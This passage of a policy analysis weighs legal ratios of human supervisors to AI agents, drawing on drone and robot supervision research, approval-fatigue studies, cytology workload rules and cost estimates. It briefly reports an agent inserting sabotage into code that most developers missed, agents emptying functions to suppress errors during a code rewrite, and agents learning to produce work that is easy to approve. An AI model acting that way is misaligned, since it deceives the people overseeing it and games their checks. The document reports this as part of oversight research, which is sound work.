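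Demonstrations also take time. The NRC took about six years to review and certify NuScale's whole design, which is tolerable for a plant that may run for 60 years. Companies update AI agents every few months, and an update can change how often an agent needs help or what kinds of mistakes it makes. If a test took even one year, the firm would already have replaced the agent by the time regulators approved its staffing. Regulators would need tests they could repeat in days, and a rule for how much an agent can change before it must be tested again.

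## How many machines one person can supervise: experiments and workload limits

A regulator that wanted to test how many AI agents one person can supervise could start from a measure that robotics researchers use. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, worked out fan-out from two times. Neglect time, NT, is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time, IT, is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again. Each robot takes up a share IT/(NT + IT) of someone's time, so the number one person can serve is

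fan-out = (NT + IT)/IT

If a robot works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, it takes up a sixth of a person's time, so the fan-out is 6. If a better robot could work alone for 56 minutes before needing the same 4 minutes, the fan-out would be 15.

Olsen and Goodrich gave several reasons to be careful with this number. A company can lengthen the neglect time just by slowing its robots down. Each interaction also tends to take more effort as a person supervises more robots, because the person has to remember what each one was doing. And a robot can seem to make good progress while it heads into a dead end, so it may need help well before anyone measures a drop in performance. Similarly, an AI agent that has misunderstood its task can keep producing plausible work.

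### Waiting for attention

The formula also assumes that robots need help one at a time. If all six stopped together, the last would wait 20 minutes for help. Requests overlap by chance too, so the table uses a standard queueing model in which the working and interaction times vary randomly (exponentially) around averages of 20 and 4 minutes.

| Robots per person | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait for attention |
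|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 0.7 minutes |
| 4 | 60% | 2.6 minutes |
| 6 | 81% | 5.7 minutes |
| 8 | 93% | 10.4 minutes |

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) reports that several studies have found operators perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. If a fifth robot would keep a person busy 72% of the time, for example, that threshold limits them to four.

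Cummings and Mitchell added the waiting time, WT, to the formula:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each robot in the example waits four minutes before anyone attends to it, the fan-out falls from 6 to 3.5.

An experiment measured real waits in a simulator, where 12 people each supervised four drones on a mission to destroy air defenses. Each person used one of four levels of automation, with three people at each level. The lowest was a table of times and targets, and the highest armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Everyone completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13.

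Operators' failure to notice that a drone needed them caused 63% of the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. These delays averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds when a drone waited because the operator was dealing with another one. Including waiting time cut the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one operator can control, by 36% to 67%, with the smallest reduction for the most automated system.

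One group had software that warned of busy periods and suggested schedule changes. In the harder session, its members became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they missed other problems. A tool meant to help people supervise more machines can therefore leave them with less attention for the rest of the job.

With only three people at each level, the comparisons between levels are weak. The comparison between the two sessions is better evidence because everyone did both. Both kinds of delay were significantly longer in the harder session. This supports a low ratio of machines to people, because a person with fewer machines has fewer events to handle. But Cummings and Mitchell never varied the number of drones, and they couldn't separate out switching costs, the time it takes to recall what a drone was doing before dealing with its problem.

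*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that the largest team a person can manage is never smaller than the fan-out and can be larger, depending on which robot the person helps first. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report a model more accurate than those based on neglect time. A legislature would be unwise to write any one formula into law.

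The harm from waiting for a supervisor depends on what the machine does in the meantime. If an agent pauses before issuing a refund, the customer is delayed, and the firm already has reason to hire enough people to prevent that. An agent that carries on with a mistake can harm others before anyone notices. A mandated ratio is more useful in the second case only if the extra supervisors notice such mistakes.

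### Developers who run several coding agents

Software developers already supervise several AI agents at once. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 14 people at a research organization who regularly did this. Eight of them usually ran three sessions at a time, and most ran between two and four. The most anyone had handled directly was eight sessions, although one developer handed small, separate problems to 20 agents in the cloud.

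The developers described the same problems as the drone operators. They often discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer, and they most consistently missed requests for clarification and error messages. One could not remember what they had told an agent in another window. Another found that when agents worked on overlapping code, reconciling the results took longer than doing the tasks one at a time.

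Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention, along with a planning tool and automatic logs. They tested it on 16 developers, who each did matched sets of six short coding tasks with and without it.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents used at once (average) | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
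| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agents the developer would be comfortable supervising | 2.56 | 4.00 |

The tool made developers faster, but it did not significantly improve their sense of control or their success in redirecting an agent. Knowing that an agent has finished is easier than judging whether its work is right. A firm could use such results to argue for a looser ratio, and it would be right about output, but it would not have shown that anyone checked the work better.

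Checking everything would require far more people than any proposed ratio would provide. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents that write 34 to 47 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, while an average adult reads about 5.3. It would therefore take six to nine people to read everything one agent wrote as it was writing. A supervisor under a 1:5 rule must choose what to look at, and the rule includes no guidance on how.

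### How often people approve an agent's requests

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command, and the answers give some idea of how closely people supervise them. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reported an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

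If 97% of the commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. The important measure is how many of the dangerous commands people reject.

Anthropic tested how often people reject dangerous requests, using 1,053 paid professional testers who knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of them. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

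This looks like the decline in vigilance that researchers find when people watch for rare problems, but that decline explains only part of the result, because testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Anthropic does not describe any tester as running several agents, so the ratio was in effect 1:1, and a stricter one would have made little difference.

The testers added little to the automated check. They caught six of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

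Real supervisors may do better than the study suggests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been people who clicked quickly from the start. And Anthropic published the study to justify replacing most permission requests with its automated check. But among real sessions that its safety system had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. That comparison could also be misleading, since users chose which mode to use and an AI model graded the harm.

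Long and colleagues cite a separate study of more than 100 developers working with coding agents, in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted into the code. Even when a monitor warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code. The most common reason was that they had hardly reviewed it.

People pay more attention to some requests for approval than to others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. A user may reject a plan only because they wanted something different, but they did read it. A supervisor who sees ten important decisions a day will probably catch more mistakes than a supervisor who sees 500 routine requests, even if both oversee the same number of agents.

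Supervision also changes with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Anthropic's figures in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

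These users seem to stop approving every step and intervene when something looks wrong. That may be a better use of their attention, but the figures don't show how many mistakes they caught or missed. Under a law that counted approvals, new users would rank as better supervisors.

### When the person is less accurate than the machine

Most ratios are based on the assumption that a person and a machine together make better decisions than the machine alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by combining the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper measures differences in performance as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations.

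| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. In one experiment on identifying birds in pictures, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In an experiment with the same design on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at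 a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right and trust it when it is wrong.

These experiments mostly predate today's AI. In an October 2026 update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine results from 420 papers on generative AI. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, and the human checks on the agents' work were small, so the second figure is less certain than the first.

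If AI agents become better than people at a task, a rule that gives a supervisor the final say on every case could therefore make the average decision worse. Supervisors may still be worth having, because the experiments measured average performance, while a law may aim to prevent a few disasters. For example, a supervisor might wrongly overrule an agent on ten small refunds but stop it from closing someone's bank account.

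In the 2026 update, combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although this was only a correlation. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of people and AI models beat both people alone and AI models alone, because people and AI made different mistakes, which partly canceled out.

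To get this benefit, the supervisor needs to form an independent opinion, because someone who sees the agent's answer first may adopt it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having supervisors record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. That takes longer than clicking "approve", so a firm that did it would need more supervisors for the same number of decisions.

### Lost skills and false assurance

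Mitchell and colleagues warn that supervisors lose skills over time. They base this warning on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator has to take over in the hardest cases. They also warn that if developers train agents on users' approvals, agents will learn from careless approvals to produce work that is easy to approve rather than correct.

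Their paper draws on other people's research rather than a new experiment, and much of the evidence on AI and lost skills is recent. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people must authorize as the work goes on. This difference is a reason to expect slower adaptation, but it does not show that people cannot adapt.

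The proposed remedies include breaks, rotating people between tasks and regular practice without AI. Adding these to a ratio costs more than the ratio alone. If every supervisor spent one day in five doing the work by hand, a firm would need 25% more supervisors to keep the same ratio. A firm that met the ratio as cheaply as possible would skip the practice, and its supervisors would gradually lose the knowledge they were hired for.

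Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues more generally against laws that rely on human oversight. Such laws let a government use an algorithm as long as a person has some oversight of the final decision. Green argues that if people can't oversee the algorithm as intended, these laws reduce scrutiny of it without fixing its flaws.

A ratio could have the same effect. A company that screens tenants with AI agents could point to its supervisors whenever someone complained, and an inspector might count the supervisors without checking how many applicants the agents wrongly rejected. Even inattentive supervisors catch some mistakes, so weak oversight isn't necessarily worse than none, but a regulator should not treat compliance with a ratio as evidence of safety.

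### The limit of 100 slides a day

US federal rules limit the workload of cytology screeners because attention runs out. Screeners examine cells under a microscope, for example from Pap tests, which detect early signs of cervical cancer. One person may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, however many laboratories that person works for. Laboratories must not use this maximum as a target.

Laboratories must also set a lower limit for anyone who needs one. According to ASCT (2012), a professional society for screeners, the laboratory supervisor bases each person's limit on performance and reassesses it at least every six months. A ratio for AI agents could likewise have a legal maximum for everyone and a lower one for supervisors who miss too much.

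Machines that prescreen slides made the limit harder to apply. They select small areas for a person to look at, called fields of view. If those look normal, the screener can stop there. If something looks abnormal, the screener has to examine the whole slide. CDC (2012) set out how laboratories should count this work:

| What the screener examines | Counts as |
|---|---|
| The selected fields only | 0.5 slides |
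| The whole slide, without prescreening | 1 slide |
| The selected fields, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides |

If a share m of prescreened slides needs a full examination, each prescreened slide counts as 0.5 + m slides on average. A screener can therefore handle 200 prescreened slides a day if none need a full examination, about 139 if 22% do, and 100 if half do.

The US Food and Drug Administration clarified this method in 2010 because the machines' instructions had been confusing. Laboratories had been counting each prescreened slide once, with a limit of 200. According to a second presentation from CDC (2012), if half of 200 prescreened slides need a full examination, those 100 slides take a whole eight-hour day at 4.8 minutes each, which leaves no time to review the fields of view on any slide.

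A fixed ratio on AI agents would have the same flaw. An agent whose work rarely needs a full check would count the same as one whose work often does, even if the second took five times as much of a supervisor's day. Counting full checks toward the limit would solve this, but it would also create an incentive to avoid them. When a screener sends a slide for full examination, for example, it counts as an additional slide toward the daily limit, so a busy laboratory has a reason to prefer that screeners find nothing suspicious.

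The right daily limit on slides is still uncertain. PathologyOutlines, an online reference for pathologists, lists limits of 100 a day in the United States, 80 in Canada, 70 in Australia, 25 to 50 in Italy and 32 in the United Kingdom. Professional recommendations in the US are also stricter than the law. One, reported by CAP Today, is that average productivity should not exceed 70 slides a day, counted the same way.

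In *Automated Cytology Workload*, a comment to federal advisers, the cytology consultant Gill (2012) said that almost any lower limit would be an improvement but that changing the number was not enough. That seems right for agents too, because a workload limit can guarantee a reviewer 4.8 minutes per case but can't ensure that the reviewer knows what to look for.

### What a ratio needs to improve oversight

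The first requirement is enough time for each case, which depends on how fast the agents work as well as how many there are. Suppose each agent completes d cases an hour, a person must review a share r of them, and each review takes t minutes. If reviews may fill 70% of a supervisor's time, or 42 minutes an hour, the most agents one person can supervise is

k = 42/(d × r × t)

The share of cases that needs human review can differ even between AI systems with similar accuracy. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems on 750 audits of patients' medical records. Two of them were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time when working alone. To meet a reliability target of 76%, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%. The amount of review a system needs depends on both how many mistakes it makes and how easy they are to pick out.

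If each system completed ten cases an hour and each review took two minutes, one person could supervise about five agents of the first kind or seven of the second. If both systems worked twice as fast, those numbers would fall below three and four, respectively. A law that fixed the ratio at 1:5 would then leave reviewers too little time with either system. To account for faster agents, the law would have to limit cases per reviewer, as the cytology rule does.

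Supervisors also need the authority to stop an agent without being punished by their employer. Reviewers under California's SB 947 have a similar authority to block a firing based on an automated system's output. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that supervisors not benefit when the agent's work is approved, and that firms remove productivity targets that discourage careful checking. A supervisor whose bonus depends on how many cases the agents finish has a reason to approve them all, whatever the ratio.

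Competence is harder to write into law. A license can show that someone once knew how to do the work, but not that they can still do it after two years of watching agents. The fake-review experiment suggests testing competence more directly, by comparing supervisors' accuracy with the agents' on a sample of cases. If the agents are much more accurate, the supervisors should probably concentrate on the rare cases the agents handle badly.

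A firm can measure oversight directly by planting known errors in the agents' work and counting how many the supervisors catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. The firm must ensure that a planted error does no harm if missed, as Anthropic did by changing only the text of the request.

Such tests need enough planted errors to be informative. If supervisors caught 40 out of 50, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The errors would also have to resemble real ones, because supervisors could learn to spot obvious fakes. Employers could also use the records to monitor employees for other purposes, a risk Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. A union might accept the tests if the employer could use the results only to set workloads and plan training.

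With this information, a regulator could allow more agents per supervisor where detection rates stayed high and fewer where they fell. NuScale's simulator tests provided similar evidence for its smaller control-room crews. Anthropic's testers caught only 14% of planted errors while supervising one agent each. A firm with similar results would need to change the supervisor's job before hiring more supervisors.

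## AI agents in use: what a ratio would count, bind and cost

An inspector enforcing a ratio on AI agents would first have to count them, and a company can organize the same work in ways that give very different counts. Suppose an online shop gets 400 refund requests an hour, and its software starts a new agent for each one. The agent reads the request, checks the order, decides and closes after three minutes. The shop starts 400 agents an hour, but only about 20 are running at once. All of them use one account with the AI model's supplier.

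The shop therefore has 1, 20 or 400 agents, depending on the definition. A 1:5 rule would require 1, 4 or 80 supervisors. Processing the refunds by hand at six minutes each would take 40 people, half the number of supervisors required under the strictest definition.

The count could go even higher, because an agent can start subordinate agents to handle parts of its task. If each refund agent started four of them for a few seconds, the shop would start 2,000 agents an hour. The count could also be lower if one agent stayed open all day and worked through the queue. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) simulated a labor market for agents. They had to limit how many jobs each agent could hold at once because an agent, unlike a person, can be in several places at the same time.

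The table compares units that a law could use.

| Unit | Count in the example | Where an inspector would find it | Easy way to lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1 | The AI supplier's customer records | Run everything through one account |
| Agents running at once | 20 | The shop's own logs | Give each agent several refunds at a time |
| Agents started | 400 an hour | The shop's own logs | Keep one agent open all day |
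| Computing time | 20 agent-hours an hour | The supplier's invoices | Use a faster model or private servers |
| Actions taken | 4,000 an hour, at ten per refund | Records of the order and payment systems | Combine several steps into one command |
| Decisions affecting people | 400 an hour | Customer and payment records | Call a refusal a request for more information |

Accounts are the easiest to count but the least useful, since one account can run any number of agents. Computing time is harder to hide if the firm buys it from a supplier, but an agent that checks its work twice uses more of it than one that doesn't check. A ratio based on computing time would therefore make careful agents more expensive to run.

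Decisions are the hardest to hide, because a customer who is refused a refund knows it and can complain. But a rule that requires one person per set number of decisions is in effect a minimum staffing level. It would also suit some kinds of work better than others. A coding agent, for example, makes thousands of small choices, few of which affect anyone the law could identify.

A firm could also stop using agents for routine work. In *The Last Human Gate*, Canale (2026) tested three AI models on reviews of company projects, such as checking whether a supplier's contract meets the rules. An ordinary program passed all 1,700 reviews when given the rules and facts in structured form. A law on AI agents would probably not count that program, although it can replace the same reviewer.

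### How many agents people supervise now

Most software developers run fewer than five agents at once, if each session counts as one agent. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* analyzed 30 days of Claude Code data and found that 84% of users never had more than two sessions active at once, and only 4.7% reached four or more. Olga Kundzich, chief technology officer of the software company Moderne, told LeadDev that a developer can manage "a couple of parallel sessions at most". A 1:5 rule that counted sessions would therefore affect fewer than 5% of these users.

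But Jellyfish Research could not see the subordinate agents that a session starts, so it would count a developer with one session and 30 agents as having one agent. Survey answers can also be hard to convert into a ratio. Temporal's *How engineers use AI agents today* (2026) asked how many agents respondents' teams were running, although some people may have answered for themselves. The 554 agent users who answered reported a median of five agents, an average of 10.7 and a maximum of 256. If a team of five shares five agents, the ratio is 1:1.

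These figures will also go out of date quickly. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 59% of respondents used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier.

A company's overall ratio of humans to agents depends on which employees count. In *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount*, Kobie (2026) reports that Bill McDermott, chief executive of the software company ServiceNow, predicts 2.5 agents for every human in the near future. At that level, a 1:5 rule would not bind if every employee counted as a supervisor, even if nobody was watching most of the agents.

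*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), puts the ratio in its research teams at 19 to 1. Agents' hours had overtaken employees' only in May, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), so a 1:5 rule could have gone from having no effect to binding within about three months.

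Anthropic employees spend about 22% of their time managing agents. If only that time counted as supervision, each hour would cover about 27 agent-hours, and a 1:5 rule would require more than five times as much supervision time. If all working time counted, Anthropic would need only 20% more staff hours, or slightly fewer agents.

Anthropic sells these agents and, the Guardian noted, could list on the stock market as soon as November. Outside researchers quoted by the newspaper questioned the motives behind the report and its framing. An agent-hour may also include a lot of idle time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of delays in the company's agent sessions came from agents waiting for a person.

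The best-documented case of one person running many agents is the rewriting of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer moved 535,000 lines of code into the programming language Rust in 11 days. Up to four automated workflows ran at once with 16 agents each, or about 64 agents in total. In each group of four agents, one wrote the code, two looked for mistakes and the fourth applied the corrections.

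At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, far more than anyone could read. Sumner mostly monitored the workflows, read samples of the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong. When agents were getting rid of error messages by leaving functions empty, for example, Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an Anthropic model before its release. The result still shows that one person can direct 64 agents on some tasks. Bun's test suite had more than a million checks that could show whether the new code behaved like the old. Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Few other jobs have tests like that. For example, no program can check whether a shop was right to refuse a refund.

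### What a 1:5 rule would cost

The Bun project used about $165,000 of computing at list prices. If 64 agents had run for all 264 hours, that would be about $10 per agent-hour. A typical American software developer costs an employer roughly $90 an hour with benefits, so a 1:5 rule could add as much as $18 to the cost of each agent-hour.

The table applies the rule to the whole project, assuming Sumner worked 12 hours a day, the law requires supervision at all times, and 64 agents ran throughout. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the work by hand.

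| Arrangement | Computing | Staff | Total | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, one engineer | $165,000 | $12,000 | $177,000 | 11 days |
| 1:5 rule, counting four workflows | $165,000 | $24,000 | $189,000 | 11 days |
| 1:5 rule, counting 64 agents | $165,000 | $309,000 | $474,000 | 11 days |
| By hand, three engineers | None | $540,000 | $540,000 | About a year |

If the law counted every agent, Bun would have needed 13 engineers on duty day and night. Paying them would have used up most of the savings, but the agents would still have been slightly cheaper than people and much faster. The staff cost is an upper estimate because it assumes the peak of 64 agents ran the whole time. If the average was half that, the staff cost would be a little over half as much.

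A company could also comply by removing the agents that look for mistakes. They made up half of the 64, so without them the project would have needed seven engineers instead of 13. A ratio that counts every agent requires as many engineers per agent for checking the work as for producing it, and the checkers are easier to do without. Unless the law exempted them, it could lead companies to replace a form of oversight that found real bugs with tired engineers reading code overnight.

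The definition matters even more in customer support. A customer service worker in the United States costs about $30 an hour with benefits, so a six-minute refund costs $3 by hand. In the shop with 400 requests an hour, supervision would cost 7.5 cents per refund if the law counted accounts, 30 cents if it counted agents running at once, and $6 if it counted every agent started. The first two definitions would hardly slow automation, but the third would end it unless the shop kept one agent open all day.

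### Work that could move abroad

A ratio is most likely to bind in office work and software, where firms can run many agents with few people. Anthropic estimates that language models could in theory perform 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations and 90% in office and administrative ones. Much of this work is also easy to move, because the employee and the customer never need to meet.

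Companies have moved call centers abroad for decades, and an American ratio could speed this up. If supervisors in another country cost $8 an hour instead of $30, a company that needed four on duty at all hours would save about $770,000 a year by hiring there. It could also contract the work out to a foreign company that runs its own AI agents. To prevent this, a state would have to regulate services provided to its residents wherever the provider is located, as California does with out-of-state pharmacies.

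As introduced in the Senate in 2025, the Keep Call Centers in America Act would make companies that move call centers abroad ineligible for some federal grants and loans. The bill would also require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with AI, and customers could ask for a person in the United States. It sets no ratio, but a right to reach a person creates work in proportion to how many customers use it. A company could not reduce that work by merging its AI agents, although it could make the person hard to reach.

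Some work is harder to move. A nurse or pharmacist generally needs a license from the state where the patient is, and someone has to be present to examine a patient or repair a boiler. A government can also attach conditions to work it pays for. A city that hires a company to run its benefits hotline could require a minimum number of local staff and withhold payment if the company fell short. The city would need to inspect only its own contractors.

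But a ratio would probably change little in much of this work. Licensed professionals often review each case already, and an AI agent can't do the in-person part. Public contracts are the main exception, because a hotline run for a city is as easy to automate as one run for a shop.

### Whether beginners would get the supervisors' jobs

So far, AI seems to affect new hiring more than existing jobs. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Anthropic's models, who reported few layoffs but reduced hiring. Anthropic's customers may not be typical, but if the pattern is general, the people most in need of protection are those who never get a first job, and a count of displaced workers can't include them.

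In an experiment, managers at 1,435 German firms said they were more likely to use AI instead of hiring a beginner when the work was standardized. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked them to imagine that they needed more capacity for entry-level work. The work was randomly described either as standardized, such as maintaining data, or as requiring judgment, such as preparing individual recommendations. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average likelihood of using AI instead of hiring was 3.2 for standardized work and about half a point lower for work requiring judgment.

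Managers also rated how important it was for a person to review the AI's work. The average rating was 4.3 out of 5 even for standardized tasks, and 0.15 points higher for complex ones. Before reading the scenario, the managers had said how they expected AI to change their hiring over the next two years.

| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Beginners | Experienced staff |
|---|---|---|
| Less hiring | 31% | 25% |
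| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| More hiring | 5.5% | 10% |

Rost and Stephany predicted that firms would hire more experienced people to oversee AI, but on average managers expected to hire fewer. Managers want people to check the AI's work, yet most apparently plan to use the staff they have. A ratio that existing employees could satisfy would therefore create few new jobs. The median firm in the survey had 38 employees, who could cover 190 agents under a 1:5 rule.

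These are managers' answers about a hypothetical case, and they don't show how many people each firm would hire. Anthropic's staff records cover actual hiring. According to the company's report, as quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), the junior share of its technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025, and the junior share of its technical staff from 21% to 14%. The company tripled in size and still hires more technical staff than before, so the number of junior hires fell less sharply than their share, if it fell at all.

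If the law required dedicated supervisors, firms like Anthropic would probably want experienced ones. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgment. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company was hiring more people with a lot of experience "because the returns on intuition are much greater than before" (The Decoder, *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*).

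A firm that saw the rule only as a cost would do the opposite and hire the cheapest people the law allowed. That could open jobs to beginners, particularly in customer support. But someone who has never processed a refund can't easily tell when an agent has processed one badly, and watching agents is a slow way to learn. A legislature could let trainees count toward the ratio if they also spent part of each week doing the work by hand under someone experienced. This rule would cost more than an ordinary ratio, and inspectors would have to check the training as well as the headcount.

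### Small firms and privately run models

A large company can spread its supervisors over many agents, while a small one may have to hire another person to add a single agent. Someone who works alone with five agents already complies with a 1:5 rule. Adding a sixth would require a second person, who might cost $60,000 a year, so many small firms would stop at five. The rule would be hardest on the kind of business envisioned in Anthropic's report, in which one founder directs many agents.

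Exempting small firms would help them, but it would also encourage larger ones to split up. A law could instead exempt low-risk agents, or allow several small firms to share a supervisor. Sharing would work for agents that handle refunds or bookkeeping, but probably not for those whose supervisor needs to know the business.

The cost would slow adoption at larger firms too. About 80% of respondents to the Temporal survey said that computing costs already limit what they do with agents. If computing costs $10 per agent-hour, a rule that adds $18 would nearly triple the total price. If demand had a price elasticity of 1, firms would then buy roughly 60% fewer agent-hours. But most developers would notice no difference if the law counted only the sessions they open themselves. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so a person is often present already.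 The rule would mainly restrict agents that work overnight or in large groups.

A ratio would also give firms a reason to run AI models privately. A firm can download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers, where no supplier records how many agents are active. An inspector would have to rely on logs that the firm controls and could delete. If the firm rents computing power, it gets a bill, but the bill doesn't show how many agents the firm ran.

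If a ratio pushed risky work onto private servers, it would weaken oversight as well as enforcement. A company that supplies a model over the internet can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but nobody can do that for a model on a private server. The ratio could therefore leave more people employed as supervisors but fewer outsiders able to notice a problem. Regulators could reduce this problem by counting decisions, which leave traces in payment and customer records whichever model made them.

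### Alternatives to a ratio

The table compares a ratio with four other policies. Wage insurance, the last of them, pays workers part of the difference in wages when they lose a job and take one that pays less.

| Policy | Jobs | Oversight | Main ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:5 ratio | More supervisors, unless firms drop agents | Ensures only that people are present | Merge agents, move work abroad, run models privately |
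| Review of specified decisions | Reviewers in proportion to serious decisions | Good if reviewers have time and knowledge | Relabel decisions, approve without reading |
| Staffing based on audits | Few where agents are accurate | Targets the agents that make mistakes | Steer auditors toward easy cases |
| Tax on agents | Depends on how the government spends the money | None by itself | Run models privately or abroad |
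| Wage insurance | Helps displaced workers into new jobs | None | Few, since payroll records show the wages |

A law could require a person to review certain decisions, such as refusing a refund of more than $200. If 5% of the shop's 400 cases an hour needed review and each review took three minutes, the reviews would fill one person's time completely. If reviewers were to be busy only 70% of the time, the shop would need one or two of them. That number would be the same whether the shop ran one agent or 400, and it would not fall as the agents got faster.

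Such reviews can protect more jobs than they seem to. Canale shows that automating most cases can increase total human work once checking, corrections and difficult cases are included. Suppose a refund takes six minutes by hand. If someone must spend four minutes checking each agent decision and another 12 correcting one in five, each refund takes an average of 6.4 minutes of human work, and the shop has no reason to use agents. A legislature would need to choose carefully which decisions require review, or it would prevent useful automation as well as harmful automation.

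Workers' preferences also favor rules for particular tasks. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao, Zope and colleagues surveyed 1,500 American workers in early 2025 and found that they welcomed automation of 46% of the tasks they rated, even after considering the risk to their jobs. A uniform ratio would make the tasks they want to hand over as expensive to automate as those they want to keep.

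Staffing based on audits would require more reviewers only where agents make too many mistakes. If auditors checked 400 random cases and found errors in 5%, the true rate would probably be between about 3% and 7%, which is precise enough to tell a good system from a bad one. They should check whole cases, because small errors add up. The best AI model in Canale's test passed 95% of individual reviews but got every review right for only 77% of projects. Audits give firms a reason to improve their agents but do little for employment, because a firm with accurate agents could employ almost nobody to check them.

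A tax on agents raises the same counting problems as a ratio, except that a tax on spending could use suppliers' invoices.

Wage insurance does not require counting agents. A call center worker who lost a job at $20 an hour and took one at $16 could receive half the difference, or about $4,000 a year. The United States offered similar insurance to older workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, paying half of their lost wages up to $10,000 over two years.

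Wage insurance helps only people who have lost a job, so it does nothing for a graduate whom no firm hires. A tax or an audit would not create a first job for that graduate either, unless the government spent money on one. Paying firms to train beginners would address this more directly than a ratio, as long as the payment depended on how many finished the training, not just how many started.
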